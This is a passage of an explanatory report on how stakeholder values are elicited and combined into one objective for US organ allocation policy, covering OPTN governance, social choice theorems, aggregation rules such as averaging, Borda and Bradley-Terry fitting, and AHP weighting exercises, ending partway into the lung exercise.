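# Merging Stakeholders' Values into One Objective for Allocating Scarce Resources

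## Why an allocation policy needs one objective

An allocation policy is a rule for sharing out something scarce. For donor organs, it ranks waiting patients each time an organ becomes available, and the patient at the top gets the first offer. A good policy should prevent deaths on the waiting list, place organs where they will add many years of life, give every kind of patient a reasonable chance, and get each organ to a hospital while it is still usable. These goals conflict, and stakeholders weigh them differently. Stakeholders are all those whose judgement counts in setting the policy (patients, donor families, clinicians, officials, members of the public). One response is to ask them for their values, combine the answers into a single numerical objective, and have a computer search for the policy that scores highest on it. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from organ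 transplantation, mostly in the United States.

### The shortage, and who writes the rules

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs US organ allocation, overseen by a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). HRSA's public page *More Donors, More Hope* lists 103,223 people on the national waiting list. The vast majority need a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). On average, 13 people die each day while waiting, according to *Organ Transplantation* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

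Transplants have risen steeply, but there are still too few to meet demand. Hart, Schladt and Snyder, in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, count 46,750 transplants in 2024, up from 29,768 in 2013, but 70,600 people joined a waiting list in 2024. For hearts, there were 4,636 transplants and 6,068 new candidates. Only 1.9 per cent of the hearts recovered from donors that year went unused, compared with 29.3 per cent of kidneys. Because nearly all recovered hearts are already used, a new rule for allocating them mostly changes who gets them.

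Congress created the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) in 1984 as a partnership of public and private bodies. The OPTN keeps the waiting list and sets allocation policy. According to HRSA's *Strengthening Oversight to Improve Patient Outcomes*, its committees, several of which focus on a single organ, draft the rules, and its Board of Directors is responsible for them. When a donor organ becomes available, an organ procurement organisation enters the donor's details into a national matching system, which ranks the compatible candidates. According to GAO, the top-ranked candidate's hospital generally has an hour to accept or refuse the organ, and after a refusal the next hospital has 30 minutes.

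The governing federal regulation, known as the Final Rule, leaves the board considerable discretion. As quoted in the OPTN heart committee's *Continuous Distribution of Hearts Update, Summer 2024*, it requires allocation policies to rest on sound medical judgement, seek the best use of donated organs, avoid wasted organs and futile transplants, and promote both patient access and efficient placement. The quoted passage does not specify how to weigh these aims against each other. For example, it does not specify how many extra deaths on the waiting list would be acceptable in exchange for longer survival after surgery.

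Committees have balanced urgency and survival differently for different organs. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, reviewed 127 articles on US organ scores and found inconsistent ethical standards behind them. The liver score ranks candidates by how soon they are likely to die without a transplant, even where a less urgent candidate would live longer with the organ. For the best fifth of donated kidneys, a different score favours the recipients with the longest expected survival. The lung score that the OPTN used until 2023 took a weighted average of urgency and survival. Part of the difference is medical, since dialysis can keep a kidney patient alive for years and nothing comparable exists for the liver, but that does not explain why any particular average was the right one for lungs.

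### From priority classes to a score

The US still allocates every organ except lungs by priority class. For hearts, the OPTN sorts candidates into classes by medical urgency, age group (adult or child), blood type and distance from the donor hospital, then orders each class by waiting time. A boundary between classes gives one consideration absolute precedence over another. In *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution*, the OPTN's ethics committee describes a candidate who ranks ahead of another because of a distance zone closer to the donor hospital. The nearer candidate stays ahead however much sicker the other becomes.

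A composite allocation score weighs attributes against one another. An attribute is a feature of a patient or a match that earns priority, such as urgency or distance. A rating scale turns each attribute into points, a weight multiplies the points, and the sum determines the candidate's rank. Suppose urgency has a weight of 0.4 and nearness a weight of 0.1, with both rated from 0 to 1. A candidate who rates 0.3 higher on urgency gains 0.12, which is more than the 0.1 that nearness can add at most, so the sicker candidate can outrank the nearer one.

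The OPTN calls its framework for replacing classes with such scores "continuous distribution". The board chose a points-based framework for all organs in 2018, and lung allocation moved to it in March 2023. HRSA reports in *A Year in Review* (2026) that it later told the OPTN to pause related policy work, following a review of organs given to candidates out of the official order.

Somebody has to choose the weights, because clinical data alone cannot determine them. The heart committee called the weighing of attributes "values laden rather than a clinical or operational question". The old classes involved the same kind of choice, but less visibly. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022), a conference abstract, describes the new weights as replacing priorities that geographical boundaries used to encode.

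The weights in a score differ from weights on the goals themselves. A weight of 40 per cent on urgency does not fix how many people will die waiting, because that also depends on who is on the list, which organs arrive and which offers hospitals refuse. A policy's outcome profile is the set of results it produces over time, such as average life years gained and the share of patients who survive the wait. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, call the outcomes the ends and the individual allocation decisions the means, and argue that stakeholders should judge the ends.

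### Two policies and a weighted sum

Policymakers might have to choose between two policies for allocating donor hearts. An urgency policy offers each heart to the candidate nearest death, while a life-years policy offers it to the candidate whose life it would lengthen most. Because hearts are scarce and these are often different people, the urgency policy will tend to produce better outcomes on the waiting list, and the life-years policy better outcomes after the operation. The results in this table are invented.

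| | Urgency policy | Life-years policy |
|---|---|---|
| One-year survival on the list | 90% | 84% |
| Score (80% = 0, 90% = 1) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Life years gained per heart | 8 | 10 |
| Score (5 years = 0, 10 years = 1) | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Neither policy is better on both goals. Some other policy might be better than both of them on every goal, and then planners wouldn't need to weigh one goal against another. But once they have made every improvement that harms no goal, any further gain on one goal means a loss on another. More goals mean more such losses. In one hypothetical pair that Zilberstein and colleagues use to illustrate their survey, one option has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than the other and yields 0.7 more life years per donor, but it lowers the transplant rate for candidates from disadvantaged communities from 62.6 to 57.2 per cent.

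A computer that searches through thousands of possible policies needs some way to rank them. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Linear utility, the simplest common kind, multiplies each goal's score by a fixed weight and adds the results:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the score on the first goal, w₁ is the weight on that goal, and n is the number of goals. Percentages and years cannot be added directly, so the table rescales both from 0 to 1.

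A nurse who puts a weight of 0.5 each on list survival and life years scores the urgency policy at 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 and the life-years policy at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.70, so she prefers the urgency policy. A donor's brother who puts 0.2 on list survival and 0.8 on life years prefers the life-years policy, which he scores at 0.88, against 0.68 for the urgency policy. The two policies score equally when the weight on list survival is 0.4, and the urgency policy scores higher above that weight.

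A weight means little unless we know the scale it applies to. If the planners had scored list survival from 60 to 100 per cent, the two policies would have scored 0.75 and 0.60 on it, a much smaller gap. The same equal weights would then have favoured the life-years policy, by 0.80 to 0.675. A report that stakeholders "give survival 50 per cent" is therefore nearly uninformative unless it also states the range of survival they had in mind.

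Using fixed weights is also an assumption. They make a rise in list survival from 80 to 81 per cent worth as much as a rise from 89 to 90, and they let a strong result on one goal make up for a very bad one on another. Some stakeholders would reject any policy that shut out the poor, whatever its other merits, so linear utility represents their values poorly.

The nurse and the brother rank the policies differently, but the country can run only one. Aggregation means combining several people's utilities, weights or rankings into one, and the merged objective is the resulting utility function. The simplest method is to average the weights, which gives 0.35 on list survival and 0.65 on life years. With these weights, the life-years policy scores higher, 0.79 to 0.74.

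The result holds only because both sets of weights add up to 1. Multiplying the nurse's weights by ten, to 5 and 5, would not change the nurse's own ranking of policies, but they would then outweigh the brother's in the average, and the urgency policy would win. Normalisation prevents this by putting different people's utilities on a common scale before combining them. Zilberstein and colleagues work with weights that sum to 1 and also with weights whose squares sum to 1. The two methods are interchangeable for a single person, because both preserve the ranking, but they can give slightly different results for a group. If the nurse and the brother normalise by squares before averaging, the merged weight on list survival is 36 per cent of the total instead of 35.

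A committee still has to make trade-offs if, instead of merging its goals into one objective, it pursues one goal and puts limits on the others. Whoever sets a limit decides how much of one goal to give up for another. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* took roughly this approach when it searched for weights that would reduce overall deaths within a set limit.

### Four steps from values to policy

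The work has four steps: choosing the goals, eliciting each person's values, merging those values, and building the policy. Zilberstein and colleagues follow this order for heart allocation. The OPTN's procedure for continuous distribution is similar, except that it starts from attributes and ends with public comment and a board vote.

Every step requires judgement, beginning with the choice of goals, because a loss that no goal measures cannot count against a policy. Zilberstein and colleagues chose six goals with the help of clinical experts: life years gained per donor, survival on the list, the share of candidates who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels. One of the disadvantaged groups is candidates from communities that score 80 or more on an index of distress, so a candidate from a community that scores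 79 falls outside it. OPTN's heart committee left survival after transplant out of the first version of its score, mainly because no existing model of it had wide enough support. The American Society of Transplant Surgeons had urged the committee to reconsider, calling survival the most important metric for potential recipients and donor families.

Elicitation means learning a person's values by asking questions, usually choices between two options. The designer of the questions decides who answers and what they compare, which may be two attributes, two patients or the outcomes of two policies. Merging the answers requires deciding how much weight each person's answers get. A plain average weights respondents equally, so a group with many respondents will dominate unless somebody corrects for it. The OPTN made such a correction in its heart exercise.

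To build the policy, analysts search for the rule that scores highest on the merged objective, often by replaying past donors and candidates in a simulation. They choose which years to replay and what kinds of rule to consider. Officials can still depart from the result. The heart committee treats the public's weights as one input among several and makes the final choice of weights for its proposal itself.

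Five kinds of evidence bear on how well merging values into one objective works. Theorems can show which desirable properties a merging rule can combine, whatever people value. Public exercises, most of which use a method of paired comparisons called the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), can show what priorities respondents state and whether patients and professionals differ. Choice experiments can show how well a set of weights predicts people's choices between particular recipients. Simulations can show what a policy built to a merged objective would have done with past donors and candidates, if hospitals had behaved as the model assumes. A policy in force can show what happens when real hospitals respond to the weights. The only US example is the lung score, which has been in use since 2023. HRSA (2026) announced in June that it is already up for amendment.

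## What theorems show about merging utilities

### Why rankings are not enough

Suppose stakeholders submit only their rankings of the candidate policies, without weights or scores. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more policies, no rule for merging such rankings can meet all of these mild conditions. The rule must accept any rankings people submit and return a complete ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one policy to another, the merged ranking must place the preferred policy higher. The merged order of any two policies may depend only on how people order those two. No one person's ranking may determine the result regardless of what everyone else submits.

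Majority voting on each pair of policies violates the condition about circles. In one example, three policies each score 1 on a different one of three goals and 0 on the other two, so a person's utility for a policy is the weight they give its goal. The numbers in this example and those below are invented.

| | Policy X | Policy Y | Policy Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Patient | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
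| Donor's mother | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The surgeon and the mother prefer X to Y, the surgeon and the patient prefer Y to Z, and the patient and the mother prefer Z to X. Whichever policy the group picks, a majority prefers another. Adding up the utilities puts Z first, X second and Y last. Arrow's result does not apply to the sum because the sum includes how strongly each person prefers one policy to another, which the rankings leave out. Adding utilities also assumes that 0.1 of the mother's utility counts for as much as 0.1 of the surgeon's.

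Merging rules differ in how much of this comparability they need, as a table in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) shows. If nobody can compare utilities across people, Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies, even when each person gives numerical utilities rather than just a ranking. Adding utilities requires comparable units, so that a gain for one person can offset a loss for another. Maximizing the utility of the least satisfied person requires comparable levels instead. Rules that add powers or logarithms of utilities also need a meaningful zero.

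A stakeholder's choices between policies reveal the ratios among their own weights, but not how much they care overall compared with other stakeholders. Planners who add utilities have to stipulate that comparison.

### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic argument for adding in 1955. He considered lotteries over outcomes, such as a policy with a 70 per cent chance of one result and a 30 per cent chance of another, and made three assumptions:

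- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The merged ranking also follows the expected value of some utility function, W.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the merged ranking is indifferent too.

The third assumption means that two lotteries with the same utility for everyone must have the same W. W therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. Now toss a coin to decide between two lotteries. Each person's utility for the coin toss lies halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and W must also lie halfway, since both are expected values. The same reasoning works for any other odds. Only one kind of function treats all mixtures in this way:

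W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, a₁ is how much u₁ counts in W, and b is a constant. If W must also rise whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, each person's a is positive. If everyone's utility is linear in the same goals, W is linear too, and its weight on each goal is an average of people's weights on that goal, so the theorem is the main formal support for averaging.

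The theorem does not determine the weights a. Doubling a person's utility function and halving their weight leaves W unchanged, so "equal importance for everyone" has no meaning until someone normalises the utilities.

Harsanyi was thinking of people's own welfare, but stakeholders in an allocation exercise mostly report how they think other people should fare. The proof still works because it uses only the mathematical form of the utilities, though its assumptions are harder to defend when the utilities express views about other people.

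The assumption about indifference is harder to justify for a panel of respondents than for everyone affected by a choice. Nobody loses if everyone affected is indifferent, but patients outside the panel may lose even when all its members are indifferent. People can also agree for incompatible reasons, which the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called spurious unanimity. A surgeon might favour wider sharing of hearts because she expects it to save the most urgent patients at some cost to long-term survival, while an official favours it because he expects the reverse. At least one of them is wrong about the facts, so their agreement is poor evidence that the policy is good. Asking people to compare specific outcomes avoids much of this problem, because the question states the outcomes and respondents don't have to predict them.

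The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the assumption that the merged ranking should follow expected utility. To apply his objection to organs, suppose one heart could go to either of two equally ill patients, and W ranks the two outcomes equally. W must then rank tossing a coin equally with giving the heart to the first patient. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. None of the usual goals measures fair procedure, but a planner can add one that does.

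The way researchers elicit utilities also doesn't match what the theorem requires. Harsanyi's utilities must describe people's attitudes to risk, but Zilberstein and colleagues, for example, asked people to choose between two certain outcomes. Someone whose choices fit a linear utility perfectly might still prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same expected utility. Strictly, then, the theorem does not apply to the numbers such a questionnaire produces.

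Averaging can still be defended more modestly, as a way of giving each respondent's opinion an equal say. That differs from giving each patient's welfare equal concern. Zilberstein and colleagues average their respondents' weights and describe the result as maximising "utilitarian social welfare over the elicited stakeholder utilities". That description is right as long as "welfare" means how far a policy satisfies the respondents' views.

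### How the choice of scale can change the winner

Suppose person A cares only about goal one, so A's weights are proportional to (1, 0). Person B cares equally about goals one and two, so B's weights are proportional to (1, 1). Policy P would raise the score on goal one by 0.10, and policy Q would raise the score on goal two by 0.27. The table compares the policies under both normalisations, one in which each person's weights sum to 1 and one in which they have unit length, meaning their squares sum to 1.

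| | Sum of 1 | Length of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's weights | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B's weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Average | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.85, 0.35) |
| Gain from P | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Gain from Q | 0.068 | 0.095 |
| Winner | P | Q |

Scaling to unit length makes B's weights total 1.41 while A's still total 1, so B has more influence on the average even though neither person's preferences have changed. This scaling generally favours people who spread their concern over many goals. With six goals, the weights of someone who values all of them equally would total 2.45, against 1 for someone who cares about a single goal.

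The scaling changes the winner only when the policies are close, which in this example means that Q's gain is between about 2.4 and 3 times P's. Zilberstein and colleagues average weight vectors of unit length, but note that weights summing to 1 would also work.

Another method is to set each person's least preferred policy at 0 and their favourite at 1. How planners scaled the goals then no longer matters, but the result depends on which policies are on the list. If the list contains P, Q and the status quo, A gives P a score of 1 and Q a score of 0, while B gives P 0.37 and Q 1. P wins by 1.37 to 1. If planners then add a policy that gains 0.40 on goal one and loses 0.45 on goal two, it becomes A's favourite and B's least preferred. P falls to 0.25 on A's scale and rises to only 0.47 on B's, while Q's scores stay the same, so Q now beats P by 1 to 0.72. Arrow's conditions forbid this kind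 of dependence on a third option.

No theorem picks out the right scaling. A careful planner can at least try several and see whether the chosen policy changes.

### Alternatives to the mean

Averaging utilities allows large gains for some people to outweigh a very bad result for another. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, give an example with two people. One action gives them utilities of 3 and 0, and the other gives them 1 each. Averaging favours the first action, while maximin, which judges an action by its lowest utility, favours the second.

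Both rules belong to a family called power means. If n people count equally, the power mean of their utilities is

M = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The number p sets how much a low utility lowers the result. At p = 1, M is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, ranking policies by M becomes ranking them by the product of the utilities, known as the Nash product. As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest utility. The next table applies these rules and Borda voting to three new policies. In a Borda vote over three options, each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and none to the last.

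| | Policy K | Policy L | Policy M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Patient | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Donor's mother | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Mean | **0.67** | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Lowest utility | 0.10 | **0.50** | 0.35 |
| Nash product | 0.09 | 0.13 | **0.19** |
| Borda points | **4** | 2 | 3 |

Maximin picks the mother's favourite, although the other two like it least. In welfare economics the rule protects the worst-off person, but here it protects the person whose opinions the policy satisfies least, who may be healthy. A single respondent with unusual views could therefore decide national policy. Planners who want to protect the worst-off patients would do better to make that one of the goals.

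The Nash product selects a compromise. It also avoids the scaling problem that arose with A and B, since multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the order unchanged. However, the order can depend on where each scale starts. Adding 1 to the mother's utility for every policy changes none of her preferences, but the products become 0.99, 0.38 and 0.73, and K now wins. Such shifts don't affect the mean's ranking, but multiplying one person's utilities can.

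Borda voting agrees with the mean in this table, but it ignores the size of the differences between utilities. If the surgeon's and the patient's utilities for K fell to 0.91 and 0.61, K would still get 4 points, but its mean would drop to 0.54 and M would have the highest mean. Borda voting therefore needs no common scale, but it breaks Arrow's condition about third options because an option's points depend on which other options are on the list.

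*Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) gives a statistical argument for Borda voting when a computer has to predict people's preferences. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organisations such as food pantries. Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each answered roughly 100 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The researchers fitted a model to each person's answers, and the models predicted about 90 per cent of comparisons correctly. For each new donation, the models would rank hundreds of possible recipients and a voting rule would merge the rankings.

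Kahng and colleagues asked which voting rules would give the same answer with the predicted rankings as with the true ones. They proved that if one option leads another by a large enough margin in average Borda points, the chance that prediction errors reverse the two shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form no cycle lack this protection. They constructed a case with clear margins in which any such rule would probably reverse a pair. Roughly, Borda points add up over many comparisons, so random errors tend to cancel, whereas a few wrong predictions can flip a narrow majority. The proof assumes that errors are independent from person to person, and they would not cancel if every model missed the same consideration.

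Newer work bounds how much total utility a voting rule can lose by ignoring the intensity of preferences. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) assumes that people are more likely to vote for an option the more they prefer it, with a number β for how sharply votes follow utilities. It proves that Borda voting loses at most a factor of β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). When β is 3, the winner delivers at least 30 per cent of the best achievable average utility. The guarantee gets weaker as β rises, because when people always vote for the slightly better option, their votes no longer show how much better they think it is. Planners can estimate Borda scores from a limited number of comparisons per person instead of complete rankings. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) bounds the error in these estimates, which shrinks as more people take part.

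### Merging exchange rates

Instead of weights, stakeholders could state exchange rates between goals, such as how many percentage points of a given transplant rate are worth one percentage point of survival on the waiting list. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and co-authors studied how to merge such rates, a problem they call "societal tradeoffs", in papers from 2015 and 2016. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest that future work on organ allocation could adapt the rules from those papers.

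The obvious method, taking the median rate for each pair of goals, can fail. Below, a rate of 3 for a:b means that one unit of goal a is worth three units of goal b.

| | a:b | b:c | a:c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second person | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Third person | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying each person's a:b rate by their b:c rate gives their a:c rate, but the same isn't true of the medians. The median rates are two units of b for one of a, and two units of c for one of b, which implies four units of c for one of a, but the median a:c rate is three. No set of weights matches all three medians, so a computer could not use them as an objective.

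Conitzer and co-authors looked for the consistent set of rates closest to what people reported. The version they favoured measures distance in logarithms, so reporting double the merged rate counts as the same amount of disagreement as reporting half of it. In this example several sets tie, including (2, 2, 4) and (2, 1.5, 3), and the planners would have to choose among them.

Averaging weights always gives consistent rates, but the rates depend on the units used to measure each goal. If each person's weights sum to 1, the averages here imply rates of 1.77, 1.79 and 3.17. Measuring goal c in units ten times as large, and converting back afterwards, would change the last rate to 3.46. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product of the three people's rates for a pair, gives 1.82, 1.82 and 3.30. These rates are consistent and do not depend on units, but people can still gain by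 exaggerating, as they can with the ordinary mean.

### Exaggerated answers

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. If at least three options can win and no single person always gets their way, a voter can sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this theorem to organ allocation, where transplant centres can have a stake in the weights they recommend.

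Rules still differ in how easily one person can change the result. In the earlier example, the nurse and the donor's brother gave survival on the list weights of 0.5 and 0.2, and the urgency policy wins if the merged weight is above 0.4. If three more people join with weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.5, the mean is 0.37 and the life-years policy wins. The nurse prefers the urgency policy. If she claims a weight of 1.0, or answers every question as if that were her weight, the mean rises to 0.47 and the urgency policy wins.

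The median stays at 0.35 if she exaggerates, because her honest answer is already above it. Understating her weight could only move the median away from what she wants. If everyone prefers a merged weight closer to their own, nobody can gain by misreporting when the rule takes the median. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers rules that must accept every possible ranking.

The median's protection against manipulation is hard to extend to a realistic number of goals. With two goals, one number fixes both weights. With three or more, the medians of the separate weights may not sum to 1, rescaling them makes some manipulation possible again, and medians of exchange rates can contradict each other. The median also ignores how far people are from the middle, so the brother could sincerely lower his weight from 0.2 to zero without changing the result.

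### One fit to everyone's answers

Analysts can pool everyone's answers and fit a single set of weights to them, instead of fitting a separate utility function for each person. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the further an option's score exceeds the alternative's, the more likely people are to choose it. Analysts then choose the weights that make the collected answers most probable. Pooling requires each person to answer only a few questions, but it can produce an objective that contradicts every respondent's preferences.

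Suppose two-thirds of respondents put 0.6 on goal one and 0.4 on goal two, and the other third put 0.3 and 0.7. The analysts ask about three policies:

| | Goal one | Goal two | Utility for the larger group | Utility for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy F | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Policy G | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Policy H | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The larger group prefers H to G and G to F, and the smaller group has the opposite order. Every pair therefore splits two to one. Nothing in the answers suggests that the step from F to G is bigger or smaller than the step from G to H, so the best fit makes the two steps equal. Going from F to G gains 0.3 on goal one and loses 0.4 on goal two, while going from G to H gains 0.2 and loses 0.1. If w is the fitted weight on goal one, then

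0.3w − 0.4(1 − w) = 0.2w − 0.1(1 − w)

and w is 0.75. No respondent puts more than 0.6 on goal one. Now consider a reform that costs 0.10 on goal one and gains 0.20 on goal two. It raises utility by 0.02 for the larger group and by 0.11 for the smaller. Everyone would approve, yet the pooled objective falls by 0.025 and rejects it.

Averaging the individual weights gives 0.5 on each goal, and the reform passes. A reform that raises everyone's fitted utility will always pass under this method, because the average of several positive changes is positive. Errors in the individual fits can still cause mistakes when a choice is close. The analysts also have to ask each person enough questions to find their weights, and three questions would not have been enough here.

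Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved a stronger result while studying how developers train language models on people's judgements. In the example, the pooled objective went wrong on a pair of options that nobody had been asked about. Ge and colleagues showed that it can also go wrong on pairs in the data, even when everyone ranks every option. Their theorem covers Bradley–Terry and a broad class of similar methods. These methods can also depart from the majority's ranking when some set of weights would reproduce it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report a wrong value in the published proof but say that correcting it restores the result.

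Ge and colleagues proved that any rule that uses only the majority's verdict on each pair will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference if its output has to be a weighted sum. They designed a rule that respects both unanimity and majorities. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some set of weights could put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others by majority vote. As an alternative, they mention fitting each person's weights first and then applying a voting rule.

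A fitted utility function can contradict a preference that everyone shares. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement among respondents limits the size of the weights, because large weights make the fit badly wrong about whoever is on the other side. The limited weight goes to comparisons that come up often or involve large differences, so the fit may get a small difference wrong even when everyone agrees on it. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that more flexible formulas do not prevent this, since unanimity can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width.

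Better questions may help more. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear fit respects unanimity in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all possible trade-offs evenly and the options always differ by the same amount, though it can still overrule a majority. The questions about F, G and H covered only a narrow range of trade-offs, but a survey designer can choose questions that cover a wider one.

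A weighted sum cannot match some group preferences, however its weights are fitted. If one policy's scores lie exactly halfway between those of two others, no set of weights can rank it above both, even if majorities prefer it to each of them. Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far an objective must depart from a weighted sum to respect unanimous and majority preferences. They add a separate correction to each option's score and make the total correction as small as possible. Because these corrections can't be applied to unseen options, the researchers also designed a method for choosing weights that violate fewer of these preferences. On a dataset of real people's preferences, it reduced violations by a modest 16 per cent compared with Bradley–Terry, and many remained.

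*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses randomly drawn weights instead of a single objective. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An earlier project had pooled 289 people's choices between patients into scores that always ranked a 30-year-old who rarely drank above one who drank heavily, although some respondents had chosen the heavy drinker. Freedman instead estimated how weights vary across the population and drew a new set at random for each patient and donor who joined the exchange, so minority views sometimes prevail. The drawback is that two patients with the same profile can get different priority by chance.

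### Learning the merging rule from past decisions

Choosing between the mean, the Nash product and maximin is a judgement about fairness. Pardeshi and colleagues propose inferring this judgement from policymakers' past decisions. Their method uses the utility each option would have given each person, and the option the policymaker chose, to search for the power mean that best explains the choices.

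Suppose, for example, that a board picked M over K and L in the table above. Preferring M to K implies a p below about 0.65, since above that K's high scores with the surgeon and the patient outweigh the mother's objection. Preferring M to L implies a p above about −1.9. This choice rules out both the mean and maximin, and further decisions would narrow the range of p.

Pardeshi and colleagues proved that the number of decisions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people if each person's weight is already known, and slightly faster than the number of people if the weights must also be learned. They tested the method on utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 stakeholders of a food charity. They chose a value of p, simulated noisy decisions from it, and checked whether the method could recover p. The estimates improved with more data and less noise. They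 varied more when p was negative, possibly because changing p then has less effect on how well the rule fits the decisions.

To use the method for organ allocation, somebody would first have to estimate how satisfied each stakeholder was with every policy the board considered, including those it rejected. The method also assumes that the board always followed some power mean. If past boards gave too little weight to one group's views, the learned rule will too.

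## Public exercises that weight patient attributes

Composite allocation scores need a weight for each attribute. Between 2020 and 2024 the OPTN asked patients, professionals and the public to help choose the weights, in separate exercises for lungs, kidneys, pancreases, livers and hearts. Every exercise used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which derives weights from judgements of how much more important one attribute is than another. The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed AHP in the 1970s for decisions with several conflicting criteria.

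### From comparisons to weights

An AHP respondent compares two attributes at a time, chooses the more important one, and rates how much more important it is on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The method treats these ratings as ratios, so a rating of 4 means that the chosen attribute should count four times as much as the other.

Suppose a respondent thinks medical urgency should count 2 times as much as paediatric status (being a child) and 8 times as much as proximity to the donor hospital, and that paediatric status should count 4 times as much as proximity. An analyst puts her answers in a comparison matrix, where each number is the importance of the row's attribute divided by that of the column's.

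| | Urgency | Paediatric status | Proximity | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2.52 | 0.62 |
| Paediatric status | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1.26 | 0.31 |
| Proximity | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The respondent supplies only the 2, the 8 and the 4, and the numbers below the diagonal are their reciprocals. To find the weights, the analyst multiplies the numbers in each row, takes the cube root of each product, and divides each cube root by the sum of all three. Saaty's own method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which always gives the same weights when there are three attributes.

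These answers fit together, because 2 × 4 = 8. Real answers often conflict, so analysts check them with a consistency ratio. Taherkhani, Sepehri and colleagues (2019), in *Identification and weighting of kidney allocation criteria*, use the standard formula:

CR = ((λ − n) / (n − 1)) / RI

Here n is the number of attributes, and λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. RI is the average value of (λ − n) / (n − 1) for matrices of random answers, about 0.58 for three attributes. By convention, analysts accept a ratio below 0.1 and otherwise ask the respondent to reconsider. If the respondent above had rated urgency only 4 times as important as proximity, the ratio would be 0.05, and her weights would be 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11. If she had rated it 2 times as important, the ratio would be 0.19, which is too high to accept.

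The scale itself can make someone with coherent views fail the consistency check. Someone who thinks urgency matters 9 times as much as paediatric status, and paediatric status 9 times as much as proximity, would need to rate urgency 81 times as important as proximity. The scale stops at 9, so the closest rating they can give is 9, and three ratings of 9 produce a consistency ratio of 0.48.

To pool respondents, analysts usually take the geometric mean of their ratings for each pair and calculate weights from the pooled matrix. If one person rates urgency 4 times as important as proximity and another rates it a quarter as important, the geometric mean is 1, a tie. The ordinary mean would favour urgency by 2.125, or proximity by 2.125 if the analyst wrote the comparison the other way round. Pooling by either method conceals disagreement. With the geometric mean, a group that splits evenly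 between 4 and 1/4 gets the same result as a group that unanimously rates the two attributes equally important.

### Lungs

The first exercise ran from August 2020 to the start of October. Alcorn (2020), in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*, reports 196 responses, 44 per cent from transplant hospital professionals and 31 per cent from patients and families. Respondents compared six attributes in 15 pairs and answered one question about transport costs. Those who finished in one sitting took eight minutes on average, about half a minute per question.

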